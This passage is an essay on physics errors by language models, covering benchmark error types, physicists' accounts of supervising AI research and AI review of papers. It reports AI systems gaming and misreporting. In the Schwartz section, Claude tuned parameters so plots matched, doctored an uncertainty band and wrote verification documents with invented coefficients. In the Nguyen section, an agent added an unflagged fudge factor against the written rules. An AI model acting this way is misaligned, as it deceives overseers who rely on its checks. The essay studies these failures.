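The fourth type, which Liu and colleagues call a strong-prior error, occurs when a familiar textbook result or convention overrides the information in the problem or the model's own derivation. In one case, Kimi K3 had to find the conserved quantity that corresponds to a particular transformation of a field. It derived the correct expression, then multiplied it by the unit of charge e so that part of it would equal the usual electric charge. The extra factor was wrong because the problem had specified the size of the transformation,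 which fixes the size of the conserved quantity.

| Type of error | Share of failures, stronger half of models | Share of failures, weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Instruction-following | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Better models fail far less often than weaker ones and substitute familiar results less often, though substitution accounts for a larger share of their failures in the table. When these shares are combined with the models' accuracy, conceptual errors fall from about 15% of all answers in the weaker half to about 1% in the stronger half, while substitutions, labeled strong-prior errors, fall only from about 4% to about 1%. The labels come from another model, Claude Opus 5. The human experts who checked its work assessed its grading but not its sorting of errors.

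Strong-prior errors are the most relevant to the question of physical meaning. Someone who goes by the look of the problem will write down what usually comes next, but someone who ties each symbol to the situation at hand should notice when a formula belongs to a different situation. Such errors are also hard to catch, because a textbook formula usually has the right dimensions and behaves sensibly in its limits even when it describes something else. Only a check on whatever makes the present problem unusual will reveal the error.

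However, some strong-prior errors have little to do with ignoring physical meaning. Kimi K3 went wrong because it gave its answer the usual physical meaning of a charge, much as Redish's physicists answered Kr² because they took r and θ to be polar coordinates. Many of the other examples involve a sign or normalization that physicists choose by convention. Since different conventions describe the same physics, a physical check can't detect a switch between them. Such a check could more plausibly catch errors like those in the five-dimensional formulas and the exploding projectile.

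People make this mistake as well. One UGPhysics question concerns a mass on a spring slowed by friction. Textbooks teach that a certain amount of friction, called critical damping, brings the mass back to its resting position fastest without overshooting. The question asks whether less friction could ever bring it back sooner, and the reference solution is "No". GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered yes. With less friction, a mass released from rest swings through the resting position after a finite time, while a critically damped one approaches it without ever reaching it. Whoever wrote the reference solution apparently overlooked the condition "without overshooting".

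### What final answers leave out

A model can reach a correct final answer through a derivation that doesn't support it. Liu and colleagues found this in 7.2% of correct answers on QFT-Bench, averaged over all the models. The rate was 20 to 40% for Meta's older Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures are rough, because a model graded the derivations and human experts agreed with its grades in only 73% of sampled cases.

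Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had to derive a number called the central charge for a theory with an adjustable parameter λ. The last expression in its calculation simplifies to a constant that does not depend on λ. The model then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and wrote the correct formula, which does depend on λ. It had replaced its own result with a familiar one, as in a strong-prior error, but here the familiar result was right and the answer received full credit.

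Some newer evaluations examine derivations as well as answers. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, a correct final formula is not enough if the question also asks for its derivation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) instructs model checkers to find the first false step in a solution, and warns that a solution with a correct final answer may still contain one. GPT-4's 2024 derivations show why this is necessary, since the prompts supplied the final equation and all of the errors were in the steps leading to it.

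Well-posed problems also spare the solver much of the work of deciding what physics applies. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, found a good question about it and made that question calculable. The Yale reviewers may have removed some more of this work by adding missing assumptions to questions, although on CritPt the repairs changed the score only slightly.

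Models' reported results are much worse when they have to choose the physics themselves. *PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 recent papers from *Physical Review Letters* into tasks that state a research goal but not how to reach it. In April 2026, the best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100. For most of the models, about half of the errors came from choosing an unsuitable theory or formula, and fewer came from faulty algebra and arithmetic. A physicist would hope to catch such unsuitable choices by thinking about the physical situation.

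The audit's doubts about older benchmarks could also apply to these results. Experts cross-checked the tasks in PRL-Bench, but experts had also reviewed CritPt at length. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers and checked intermediate results against a fixed list, so a valid but unexpected approach could have lost points. All six models tested are at least one generation older than those of late 2026.

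Unsolved problems leave even more choices to the solver. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics, in *OpenProblemBench*. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14.0% judged solved, while the others scored between 2.4% and 7.0%. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and got no complete solutions. Human experts had not solved these problems either, so a model's failure to solve them is weak evidence that it neglects physical meaning.

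Li and colleagues found that the models often claimed more than they had shown, for example by treating a finite number of checked cases as proof for infinitely many, or by leaving an exceptional case out of a classification. The second mistake resembles the overlooked case of t = 0 in the audit. There were no reference solutions, so four of the seven models judged every attempted solution, including their own. They disagreed considerably. Two credited GPT-6 Astra with nine solved problems, one with 13 and one with 15.

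## Reports from physicists who supervised AI research

Most benchmarks record only whether a model's final answer is right. A physicist who works with a model on a research project also sees the mistakes it makes along the way and can report what revealed them. Several physicists published accounts of such projects between November 2025 and August 2026.

These accounts can show that a certain kind of error happens and that a certain check caught it, but not how often, because the authors chose which problems to attempt and which mistakes to describe. Hardly any had a comparison, such as a student doing the same project, and errors that nobody noticed are missing. Some authors also had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic published the most detailed account on its website, and OpenAI employees co-wrote another. This interest is a better reason to doubt their estimates of time saved than their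 lists of mistakes.

The models in these reports were mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and versions of GPT-5, which were old by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of a set of unpublished research calculations. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to reproduce the core of a PhD thesis that had taken its author a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

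### The shape of a particle collision

*Vibe Physics* (March 2026) describes how the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He limited himself to text prompts, which could include work by GPT and Gemini, and did not edit any files. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student and was confident he could solve it himself.

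When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter is a number that describes the overall shape of the debris. It is 0 if everything flies along one line and 1 if the particles fly out evenly in all directions. To calculate it, physicists find how the motion divides among three perpendicular axes. If the shares are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which add up to 1, then

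C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁).

Three particles whose momenta add up to zero always fly in one plane. One share is then zero and the other two add up to 1, so C can be at most 3/4. It reaches that value when the three particles have equal energies and fly apart at 120°. C can exceed 3/4 only if there is at least a fourth particle, moving out of the plane.

The simplest approximation includes only three particles, so the predicted distribution of C drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next one includes a fourth particle, but it contains terms such as ln²(C − 3/4), which grow without bound as C approaches 3/4 from above. Physicists expect a smooth curve, which they can get by adding up the largest terms from every order of approximation. Claude's task was to carry out this procedure, called resummation.

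### What went wrong and what exposed it

By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with plots that matched a simulation. The draft looked professional at first, but Schwartz found problems when reading it closely.

He describes three kinds of mistakes. In some, Claude ignored physical meaning, so an equation described a different situation from the one at hand. Others were bookkeeping errors, such as a wrong factor or mixed-up conventions. In the rest, Claude presented something as checked when it wasn't.

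| Error | What exposed it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Central formula carried over from a different physical system | Hours of work by Schwartz, who traced the fault to the description of the jets | Ignored meaning |
| Low-energy radiation said to raise C in simple proportion to its energy | Schwartz doubted the set-up and asked for a derivation from scratch | Ignored meaning |
| Computer code that simplified a formula to resemble other examples | Hours of debugging | Ignored meaning |
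| Missing terms and a leftover ln 4π | Schwartz's own reading, after three models had missed them | Bookkeeping |
| Parameters adjusted so that plots matched | Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3 | False report |
| Uncertainty band with one source of uncertainty left out and the curve smoothed | A plot that looked too good | False report |
| "Verification" documents with invented coefficients | The coefficients were not in the paper | False report |

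The central formula breaks the calculation into factors. One describes the production of the three original particles, another describes the low-energy radiation, and each particle has its own factor for how it widens into a jet. In writing the formula, Claude had copied from another physical system without making the necessary changes, and every later result depended on the formula. Schwartz also missed the error at first because the formula looked natural. After hours of checking, he told Claude that its description of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new one from first principles. Claude did so and corrected the later results.

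The essay does not name the other system, but the finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), explains why the usual description of a jet fails here. That description depends only on the jet's total mass, which grows as the particles in the jet spread apart in any direction. Near C = 3/4, the direction matters. If one of the three particles splits into two that stay in the plane, the event is still flat and C cannot exceed 3/4, but C can exceed 3/4 if the two fly apart above and below the plane. A formula that depends only on the mass treats both cases alike, so testing it on a split within the plane would be enough to reject it.

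The same special case refutes the claim about low-energy radiation. Claude had asserted, without deriving it, that a particle of energy ω raises C by roughly ω/Q, where Q is the total energy. The claim passes a dimensional check, since C and ω/Q are both pure numbers. But a particle emitted in the plane leaves the event flat, so it can't raise C above 3/4.

The correct result depends on k, the part of the particle's momentum that points out of the plane. The particle gives the third axis a share of k²/(ωQ). If that share is a small number ε and the other two are equal, the definition of C gives about 3/4 + 3ε/2, so the increase is

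(3/2)k²/(ωQ).

This is zero for a particle in the plane. It is also the same for k and −k, as it must be, because an event and its mirror image have the same shape. An increase proportional to k itself would be wrong because it would change sign between the two.

Schwartz found both errors by reading critically and asking for derivations, and his account doesn't mention either test. Still, checking physical meaning should catch this kind of mistake. The check relies on flat events staying at or below 3/4, an expectation that appears early in the paper.

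### Checks that took five minutes

Schwartz found that Claude did not know what to check, so he had to lead it through the field's standard tests. One concerns an energy scale that physicists introduce when they separate the calculation into factors. The scale is arbitrary, so the final prediction must not depend on it, up to the accuracy of the calculation. Another test is to expand the resummed formula in powers of the strength of the force and confirm that the first few terms agree with the ordinary calculation. Each check revealed bugs in the equations or the code.

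Claude understood these requests even when they were brief, and ran each check in about five minutes. Schwartz estimates that a student who had to learn the method might need two weeks for each. So Claude seems to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it until asked, much as students used a long, skinny ellipse only after an interviewer mentioned it. For standard tests, a written list might do some of the supervisor's work. A list would have helped less with the borrowed formula, because someone first had to suspect that this problem needed a different description of jets.

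Claude also tended to stop looking for errors once it had found one. Schwartz had to repeat the request until it found nothing new, and even that was unreliable. He discovered the doctored uncertainty band after Claude had reported that nothing was left to fix.

He therefore had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations, and took agreement among the three as a good sign. The models caught errors in each other's work, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. But in a few cases all three missed the same terms. None correctly applied a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray ln 4π. A dimensional check would also miss this error, because ln 4π is a pure number. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods, because models trained on much of the same literature may have picked up the same habits.

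Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student, but nobody tested this. The paper has some support apart from his judgement, because its predictions agree with a simulation of collisions and its leading term reproduces a result that two other physicists had published.

### Assumptions from simpler problems

A comparison with numerical data exposed a borrowed assumption more quickly in *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model* (Pozsgay and Vona, 2026). Pozsgay and Vona asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro to solve three spin chains with no published solution. A spin chain is a row of quantum magnets, each pointing up or down. A down spin among up spins behaves like a particle that moves along the row. In the simplest chains, a collision of many particles amounts to a series of collisions between pairs, so one can solve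 the problem for two particles and extend the equations to any number.

The model sometimes made this extension without checking that the conditions for it held. For a short chain, an ordinary program can calculate all the possible energies directly, and these did not match the energies from the model's equations. After the researchers pointed this out, the model switched to the nested Bethe ansatz, a more elaborate method that can handle several kinds of particle. The researchers did not have to tell it to use that method.

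Physicists can get the same warning from a physical picture before computing an energy. In one of the three chains, particles hop two sites at a time, so a particle that starts on an odd-numbered site never reaches an even-numbered one. The chain therefore has two kinds of particle, and Pozsgay and Vona expected from the start that it would need the nested method.

Most of the model's other mistakes were bookkeeping slips, such as an extra minus sign or two momenta in the wrong order. Pozsgay and Vona say a human researcher could easily make them too before settling on conventions. They report that the model solved all three chains, and that they were surprised by a structure it found in the hardest one. But their problems were unusually easy to check, and they warn that exact energies won't always be available for comparison.

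In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 work alone and varied what it read beforehand. They connected it to Maple, a computer algebra program, and gave it nine problems about modified theories of gravity. For each theory, it had to find which small ripples could travel through space-time. Claude solved five problems with ten worked examples, and also five with three representative examples. When the researchers replaced one of the three with an example aimed at its earlier mistakes, it solved seven. With only a general description of the method, it solved three. Claude attempted each problem only once per condition, so small differences could be due to chance.

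Maple could do the algebra, but Claude had to decide what to calculate, and several failures came from those decisions. Some problems specified a "flat background", by which Hell and Thiele meant the space-time of special relativity, which does not expand. Claude often took it to mean an expanding universe in which space obeys ordinary geometry, which cosmologists also call flat. The wording was partly at fault, and the researchers fixed it by adding a sentence to the prompt. In another run, Claude solved the non-expanding case correctly, decided the result was too trivial, and went on to solve the wrong problem.

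A more serious error involved equations with too many time derivatives. One can simplify these by replacing an acceleration with a new variable, χ, as long as one adds the condition that χ equals that acceleration. Claude repeatedly left out the condition, so its χ was unrelated to the original motion and its equations described a different system.

The improved examples led to a new error. They contained ripples only in space-time itself, but some of the test problems also had a separate field that could ripple. Claude imitated the examples and held that field still. As with the formula for the jets, a procedure that was correct for one system was wrong for another.

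Claude did better than Hell and Thiele expected on subtleties they had planted. Most of the theories had several possible background solutions, and Claude noticed nearly all of these branches. Hell and Thiele believe that an experienced supervisor would have caught its errors, but the experiment did not test this because it had no supervisor.

### Checks that never happened

Schwartz's most troubling examples concern the checks themselves. In some of the plots, Claude adjusted parameters until theory and simulation agreed instead of looking for the error that made them disagree. When he asked it to combine three sources of uncertainty into an uncertainty band, Claude decided that one was too large, dropped it, and smoothed the curve to make it look better. The corrected plot in the paper looks similar to the doctored one, so nobody could have told which to trust by looking at them.

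When he asked for proof that the formulas had the right expansion, Claude wrote documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. It justified them by saying it had constructed them to satisfy a standard consistency condition, but whether they satisfied that condition was what needed to be tested. Hahn and colleagues saw the same circularity in students who defended a special case by appealing to their own "correct mathematics".

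Pozsgay and Vona saw something similar with the spin chains when they asked the model to compare the energies from its equations with the exact ones. It wrote and ran suitable programs, but sometimes reported energies that did not exist in the chain. In their experience, this happened only when the derivation contained a mistake that an honest comparison would have revealed. They therefore calculated the exact energies with a separate program every time.

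These failures have little to do with whether a model attaches meaning to its symbols. A model could choose a good physical check and still misreport the result. The spin-chain researchers' remedy works in either case, because a program produces the test result and the model cannot rewrite it. But even a genuine test can mislead if the model is free to adjust its formula until the test passes.

### A number that passed every test

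In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over 12 working days as it wrote software to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent used Sonnet and Opus models, whose versions the paper does not give. An established program supplied correct outputs for comparison.

Nguyen counted 15 issues over 57 sessions, and the agent resolved ten of them alone. Many were bookkeeping slips, such as storing a table of numbers by rows when the next program expected columns. Nguyen sped up two more fixes by noticing that results were the wrong size. According to the main text, one of these errors was a stray factor of h³, where h represents the expansion rate of the universe. The factor changed the height of a curve but not its shape, so tests that compared shapes missed it. An appendix credits this fix to the agent alone, so such attributions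 are uncertain.

The other three issues required Nguyen's judgement about the physics. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us. These motions distort the map of galaxies along the line of sight but not across it. They also blur a faint pattern that sound waves in the early universe left in the arrangement of galaxies. The agent had assumed in its program that the blurring is the same in every direction.

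The correct formula for the amount of blurring is

(1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)s²,

where f is the rate at which clusters of matter grow, μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, and σ² and s² measure how far matter has moved. Across the line of sight, μ is 0 and the formula gives σ². Along it, μ is 1 and the result is (1 + f)²σ². The two agree only if f is zero, in which case nothing is growing and the motions that cause the difference are absent.

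The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients inside a program that couldn't represent this difference. Each change improved one output and made another worse, and the errors stayed between 8% and 86%. Nguyen then asked it to consider whether the whole structure was wrong, without mentioning any physics, but the agent defended its design and carried on. It rebuilt the program only after Nguyen told it that the blurring depends on direction. The rebuild took one session, and the errors fell to about 1–2%. The agent had noticed earlier that the established program contained a second, more complex method that handled this dependence.

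Two outputs were still slightly off. The agent multiplied one term in its formula by a number α, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought everything within 1%. All the tests passed. Nguyen's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated α as an ordinary parameter and didn't flag it.

Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it corresponded to nothing. Nguyen also set α to zero, which raised errors above 1% in outputs that should not have needed a correction. Nguyen credits this limiting-case test with exposing the problem, but the test is weak evidence on its own, because removing a genuine physical term would also make predictions worse. The stronger evidence is that the program passed every test without any tuned number once it used direction-dependent blurring throughout.

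A dimensional check could not have caught α, which is a pure number. Nguyen recommends testing at other values of the cosmological parameters, which might expose such a patch. The project already included tests of this kind, but they weren't what caught the error.

Nguyen concludes that the quality of supervision mattered more than the model's capability, but a single project that did not compare models or supervisors can't establish this. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record contains no cases where human advice made things worse. The session transcripts no longer exist.

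A later project had a similar mix of problems. *Aether.jl* (2026) describes software for simulating magnetized gas and dust, which a coding agent wrote over 60 sessions. The agent's first attempt worked in a third of the sessions. Many corrections concerned overcomplicated or slow code, but a physicist had to diagnose at least one fault.

### A formula for gluons

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) reports a success that other physicists can check without relying on the team's account of the project. The paper is about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a number called an amplitude to calculate how likely a process is. Each gluon spins either along its direction of motion (plus) or against it (minus). A standard argument implies that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly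 one gluon is minus and the rest are plus.

The argument does not cover the case where the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This can't happen to real gluons in ordinary space-time, but it can in a mathematical version of space-time with two dimensions of time. The amplitude in this case is not zero, and its general expression already has 32 terms for six gluons. According to Harvard (2026), Andrew Strominger, a physicist on the team, had stalled on proving a conjecture about gluons before the collaboration with OpenAI.

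In one region of the possible momenta, the expressions for up to six gluons simplify to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula for any number n of gluons, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The formula multiplies n − 2 factors, each equal to ½(s + t), where s and t are +1 or −1 depending on the momenta. Each factor, and therefore the whole amplitude, is 1, 0 or −1.

No experiment can test this result, so Guevara and colleagues checked it against conditions that any correct amplitude must meet. One of these, Weinberg's soft theorem, requires that as the energy of one gluon goes to zero, the amplitude becomes the amplitude for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor. This is easy to check for the last gluon. Conservation of momentum turns the last factor in the formula's product into the one the theorem requires, and the other factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons.

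Another condition, called U(1) decoupling, comes from replacing one gluon with a photon-like particle, which does not interact with gluons. The amplitude for that process must be zero, so the amplitudes for all the positions of that gluon in the sequence must add up to zero. With three gluons there are only two orderings, and their amplitudes are +1 and −1, or the reverse, because the three momenta add up to zero. The amplitude must also stay the same if one starts counting from a different gluon (cyclicity), and the amplitudes for different orderings must satisfy a further set of equations, the Kleiss–Kuijf relations.

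A wrong formula could pass several of these tests, as the two-block formula with squared masses did. But the team also checked the result by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to summing every Feynman diagram. Given this check and the published proof, OpenAI's stake in the result has little bearing on whether the formula is correct. That stake matters more for judging how capable the models were, because the paper doesn't report how many conjectures failed, and the physicists had already chosen the problem and found the gap in the standard argument.

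### A test for the wrong property

A criterion that GPT-5 proposed in 2025 fared less well. In nonlinear theories of quantum mechanics, unlike the ordinary theory, the rule by which a system changes depends on the system's current state. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) asks whether such theories can be compatible with relativity.

The criterion starts from slicing space-time into successive moments. Relativity allows many ways to do this, and predictions must not depend on which one a physicist uses. If someone pushes a slice slightly forward in time at two places too far apart for light to travel between them, the order of the pushes shouldn't matter. Hsu expressed this requirement as an equation and applied it to three nonlinear theories. Two failed, and the third, proposed by the physicist Steven Weinberg, passed under a standard assumption about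 distant measurements. Hsu then argued that this assumption does not hold in nonlinear theories.

According to Hsu's paper, AI models mainly checked results, formatted the text and explored related work. In a separate account, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu credits GPT-5 with the main idea. The account also describes a method in which some copies of a model propose steps and others look for mistakes.

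Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the criterion tests the wrong property. The two theories that failed were both nonlocal, meaning that what happens at one point depends directly on distant points. A nonlocal theory fails the test even if it is linear. Weinberg's theory, which is local and nonlinear, passes, although Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown around 1990 that such a theory conflicts with relativity.

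Oppenheim shows the conflict with two distant particles whose spins always turn out to be opposite. In a theory like Weinberg's, the energy of Bob's particle can include a term proportional to its average spin. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so the average and the term are both zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's must be down. Its average is now −1 and the term appears immediately, however far away Bob is. GPT-5's criterion doesn't cover linked particles of this kind, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

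This is an error of physical meaning even if every line of algebra is correct. One can reveal it by testing the criterion on two cases with known answers, a linear theory that fails and a nonlinear theory that passes although it should not. Hsu's paper already contained the second case, but Hsu tried to explain it away with an additional argument that Oppenheim considers unjustified.

Experts don't agree on what should replace it. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that Hsu's central claim is false. According to Diósi, a local nonlinear theory gives the same predictions for every slicing, and the faster-than-light influences come from measurements on linked particles. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, accepts that the test detects nonlocality but thinks it could help rule out one of the failed theories, whose designers had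 tried to avoid faster-than-light signals. Kajuri also points to an older result by Torre and Varadarajan that casts doubt on evolving quantum fields between arbitrary slices. Hsu replied that this result concerns evolution between distant slices and does not affect the small steps in the criterion.

Part of the complaint was that the question had not been worth asking. In his later essay *Claude-shaped science* (2026), Schwartz describes a milder version of this problem. When Claude looked for uses of his methods in other sciences, the connections it found were often technically correct but unremarkable until specialists steered it towards questions that mattered to them.

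Oppenheim asked three other models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review Hsu's paper, and none identified the flaw in the criterion without explicit prompting. Once prompted, GPT-5.1 agreed that the challenge was "exactly the right one". Oppenheim had also missed the flaw at first. The original version of the blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) called the paper unnecessary but gave no reason to think it wrong, and Oppenheim added the more serious objection after a closer look.

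## Language models as checkers of physics

The models that overlooked the flaw in Hsu's criterion and the missing terms in Schwartz's calculation date from late 2025. Less than a year later, a newer model was finding mistakes that specialists had made in their own fields.

### Experts corrected by a model

The clearest cases come from TheoPhysEval, the set of 50 unpublished research problems. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90% of them. Kagan-Kans reports that the team then showed the model the experts' solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the solutions. Chandra and colleagues report that the experts then found subtle errors in their solutions, and that each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50, so about five of the experts' solutions must have been wrong.

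The team's question assumed that Astra was at fault, which would have made it easy for the model to give in. In other ways, the conditions favoured finding errors. Astra had already worked out its own answer to each problem, and the answers were numbers that were hard to guess. A mismatch therefore meant that one of the two derivations was probably wrong, and whoever wrote the solution could look for the fault. Nobody had the same reason to re-examine solutions that agreed with Astra's, so any error shared by the expert and the model would remain. Comparing two numbers also requires no physical check, since it exposes a dropped factor of 2 as readily as a wrong assumption about the system.

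Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible, although it solved both when it could search.

Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the faulty solutions. He now gives Astra one of his old papers each day and told Kagan-Kans that it has comments on nearly all of them. His account doesn't show how many of the comments are correct. OpenAI gives him his subscription for free.

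In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper he had co-written, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time. However, he had no way to count the errors that the AI missed. His test was also in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof is wrong, while astrophysicists may reasonably disagree about whether a simulation matches observations.

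### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer published a list of 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified in astrophysics papers. According to the announcement, the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, criticized the project in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026). He points out that most of the audit was a shallow screen of 50,269 papers for things like chatbot phrases, shared text, retractions and leftover "TODO" notes, which found very little wrong. The project checked only 659 papers in detail, the 200 most cited and 459 added later. The 872 errors come from these papers, an average of 1.3 per paper.

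Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few entries about papers he knew. The first on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on the mass-metallicity relation, the tendency of galaxies with more stars to contain a larger proportion of heavy elements. Ma and colleagues report that simulated galaxies reproduce how this relation has changed over cosmic time. Claude objected that the agreement relies on mixing calibrations.

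A calibration is a formula that converts the brightness of certain lines in a galaxy's spectrum into an abundance of heavy elements. Two calibrations can give different abundances for the same galaxy, so someone who uses one for nearby galaxies and another for distant ones could mistake a difference between formulas for a change over time. The objection is therefore reasonable in principle, but Claude's proposed correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, PP04. Torrey explained that astronomers generally avoid this because individual calibrations have known uncertainties. He thought the paper's claim was perhaps generous, but said that evidence supported it and that it was not an error. Torrey co-wrote a study that criticizes the same claim, so he is unlikely to be biased in the paper's favour.

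Claude needed to know how far astronomers trust each formula, which they learn from years of comparing the formulas. Checking units or limiting cases would not have helped here.

Torrey also examined the fourth entry, about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on including exploding stars in galaxy simulations. The method gives each neighbouring parcel of gas a push away from the star. It then multiplies the push by a "boost", because the simulation is too coarse to follow the early growth of the blast. According to Claude, applying the boost to each neighbour separately breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims.

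A boost can be consistent with conservation of momentum, because the hot gas inside the blast keeps pushing outwards and the outward momentum can grow several times over while the momenta in opposite directions still cancel. If the boosts differ, however, they can leave a net momentum. Suppose two parcels on opposite sides of the star each receive a push of 10 units. Multiplying both by 5 gives 50 units in each direction, which cancel, but multiplying one by 5 and the other by 6 leaves a net push of 10 units. To decide whether the paper contains an error, a reviewer has to know how the complete method sets the boosts and exactly what the paper claims to conserve. To call the error "major", the reviewer would also have to show that the leftover push is large enough to change a simulated galaxy.

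Torrey's examples can't show what share of the 872 entries is wrong, because he looked at only a few and chose papers he knew. But even an accurate model could add many false entries to such a list. If it assessed 50 claims in each of the 659 papers and wrongly flagged 1% of those claims, it would report about 330 errors that did not exist.

### Planting an error that algebra can't find

Lists like this one are hard to evaluate because nobody knows beforehand which papers contain errors. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) proposes taking a published paper as correct and planting an error in it. A reviewer may then find the planted error, miss it, object to a correct step, or find a real error that was already in the paper. Only missing the planted error and objecting to a correct step are failures, but an automatic grader can't tell an objection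 to a correct step from the discovery of a real error. The first grading of TheoPhysEval had the same problem when it marked Astra's correct answers as wrong.

The instructions also affect how hard the task is. A model told that a paper contains an error only has to find the most likely candidate, while a model told to review the paper also has to judge whether anything is wrong. Abram considers the review task more realistic and far harder.

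Abram also points out that a crude error, such as a flipped sign, tests only algebra. In the problem of the block on the table and the hanging weight, the starting equations are T = m₁a and m₂g − T = m₂a. Someone could plant an error by writing the sum of these equations as m₂g = (m₁ − m₂)a. A computer algebra program would catch this without any information about blocks or strings, because the result does not follow from the starting equations.

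To test physical understanding, Abram recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, for example a formula used outside the conditions in which it holds. One could replace the second starting equation with T = m₂g and explain that the string has to support the weight of the hanging block. Combining this with T = m₁a gives

a = m₂g/m₁.

Now every line follows from the earlier ones, and the units are right. But the tension equals the weight only when the hanging block is at rest or moving at constant speed. Here the block accelerates downwards, so the tension must be less than its weight. The result is also wrong. As m₁ goes to zero, the acceleration grows without bound instead of approaching g, and for equal masses it is g instead of g/2. A second derivation might not reveal the problem, because an energy calculation that left out the hanging block's kinetic energy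 would give the same formula.

Anyone who plants an error in a paper must also make sure that it is actually wrong in that context. This formula exceeds the correct acceleration by the fraction m₂/m₁, which is only 1% for a 20-gram weight pulling a 2-kilogram block. A paper explicitly limited to very light weights could use the formula as an approximation, and a reviewer would be right to accept it.

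### Planted errors in astrophysics papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and gave AI reviewers both the altered and the clean copies. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 missed 39% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 47%. The team's own system, Skepthical, missed 29%. It combines several models with computer algebra, unit checks, short programs and a step that retrieves the cited papers. On the clean copies, 3% to 5% of the three systems' objections were clearly false.

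Across the stronger systems, 30% of objections to mathematics were false, compared with 3% of general objections. Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which of these objections were false, so the figures may leave out mistakes that the module made when reviewing and repeated when judging.

The planted mathematical errors included flipped signs, dropped normalization factors and equations with impossible dimensions. By Abram's standard, most of these test algebra or units rather than understanding of the physical situation. The models' failure to find more of them therefore shows a weakness in routine checking, which existing programs could partly make up for.

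Models missed some errors because they did not use the tools they had. In one setup, Claude Opus 4.7 could run programs and download papers. When prompted only for a referee report, it ran no scripts and found 29% of the errors. With long instructions for each type of check, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61%. Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper. It found 27% of the planted citation errors, such as a misquoted value or a reversed conclusion, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve the papers, found 47%.

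These models are older than the ones that corrected the experts, and error detection has improved quickly in at least one other field, policy research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best models found about 30% of planted errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026.

Planted errors may also differ from those that people make, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) acknowledges of its own 100 planted errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* avoids this problem by using 91 real errors from 83 papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21% of them, but the test used models from 2025.

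### Checking a colleague's calculation

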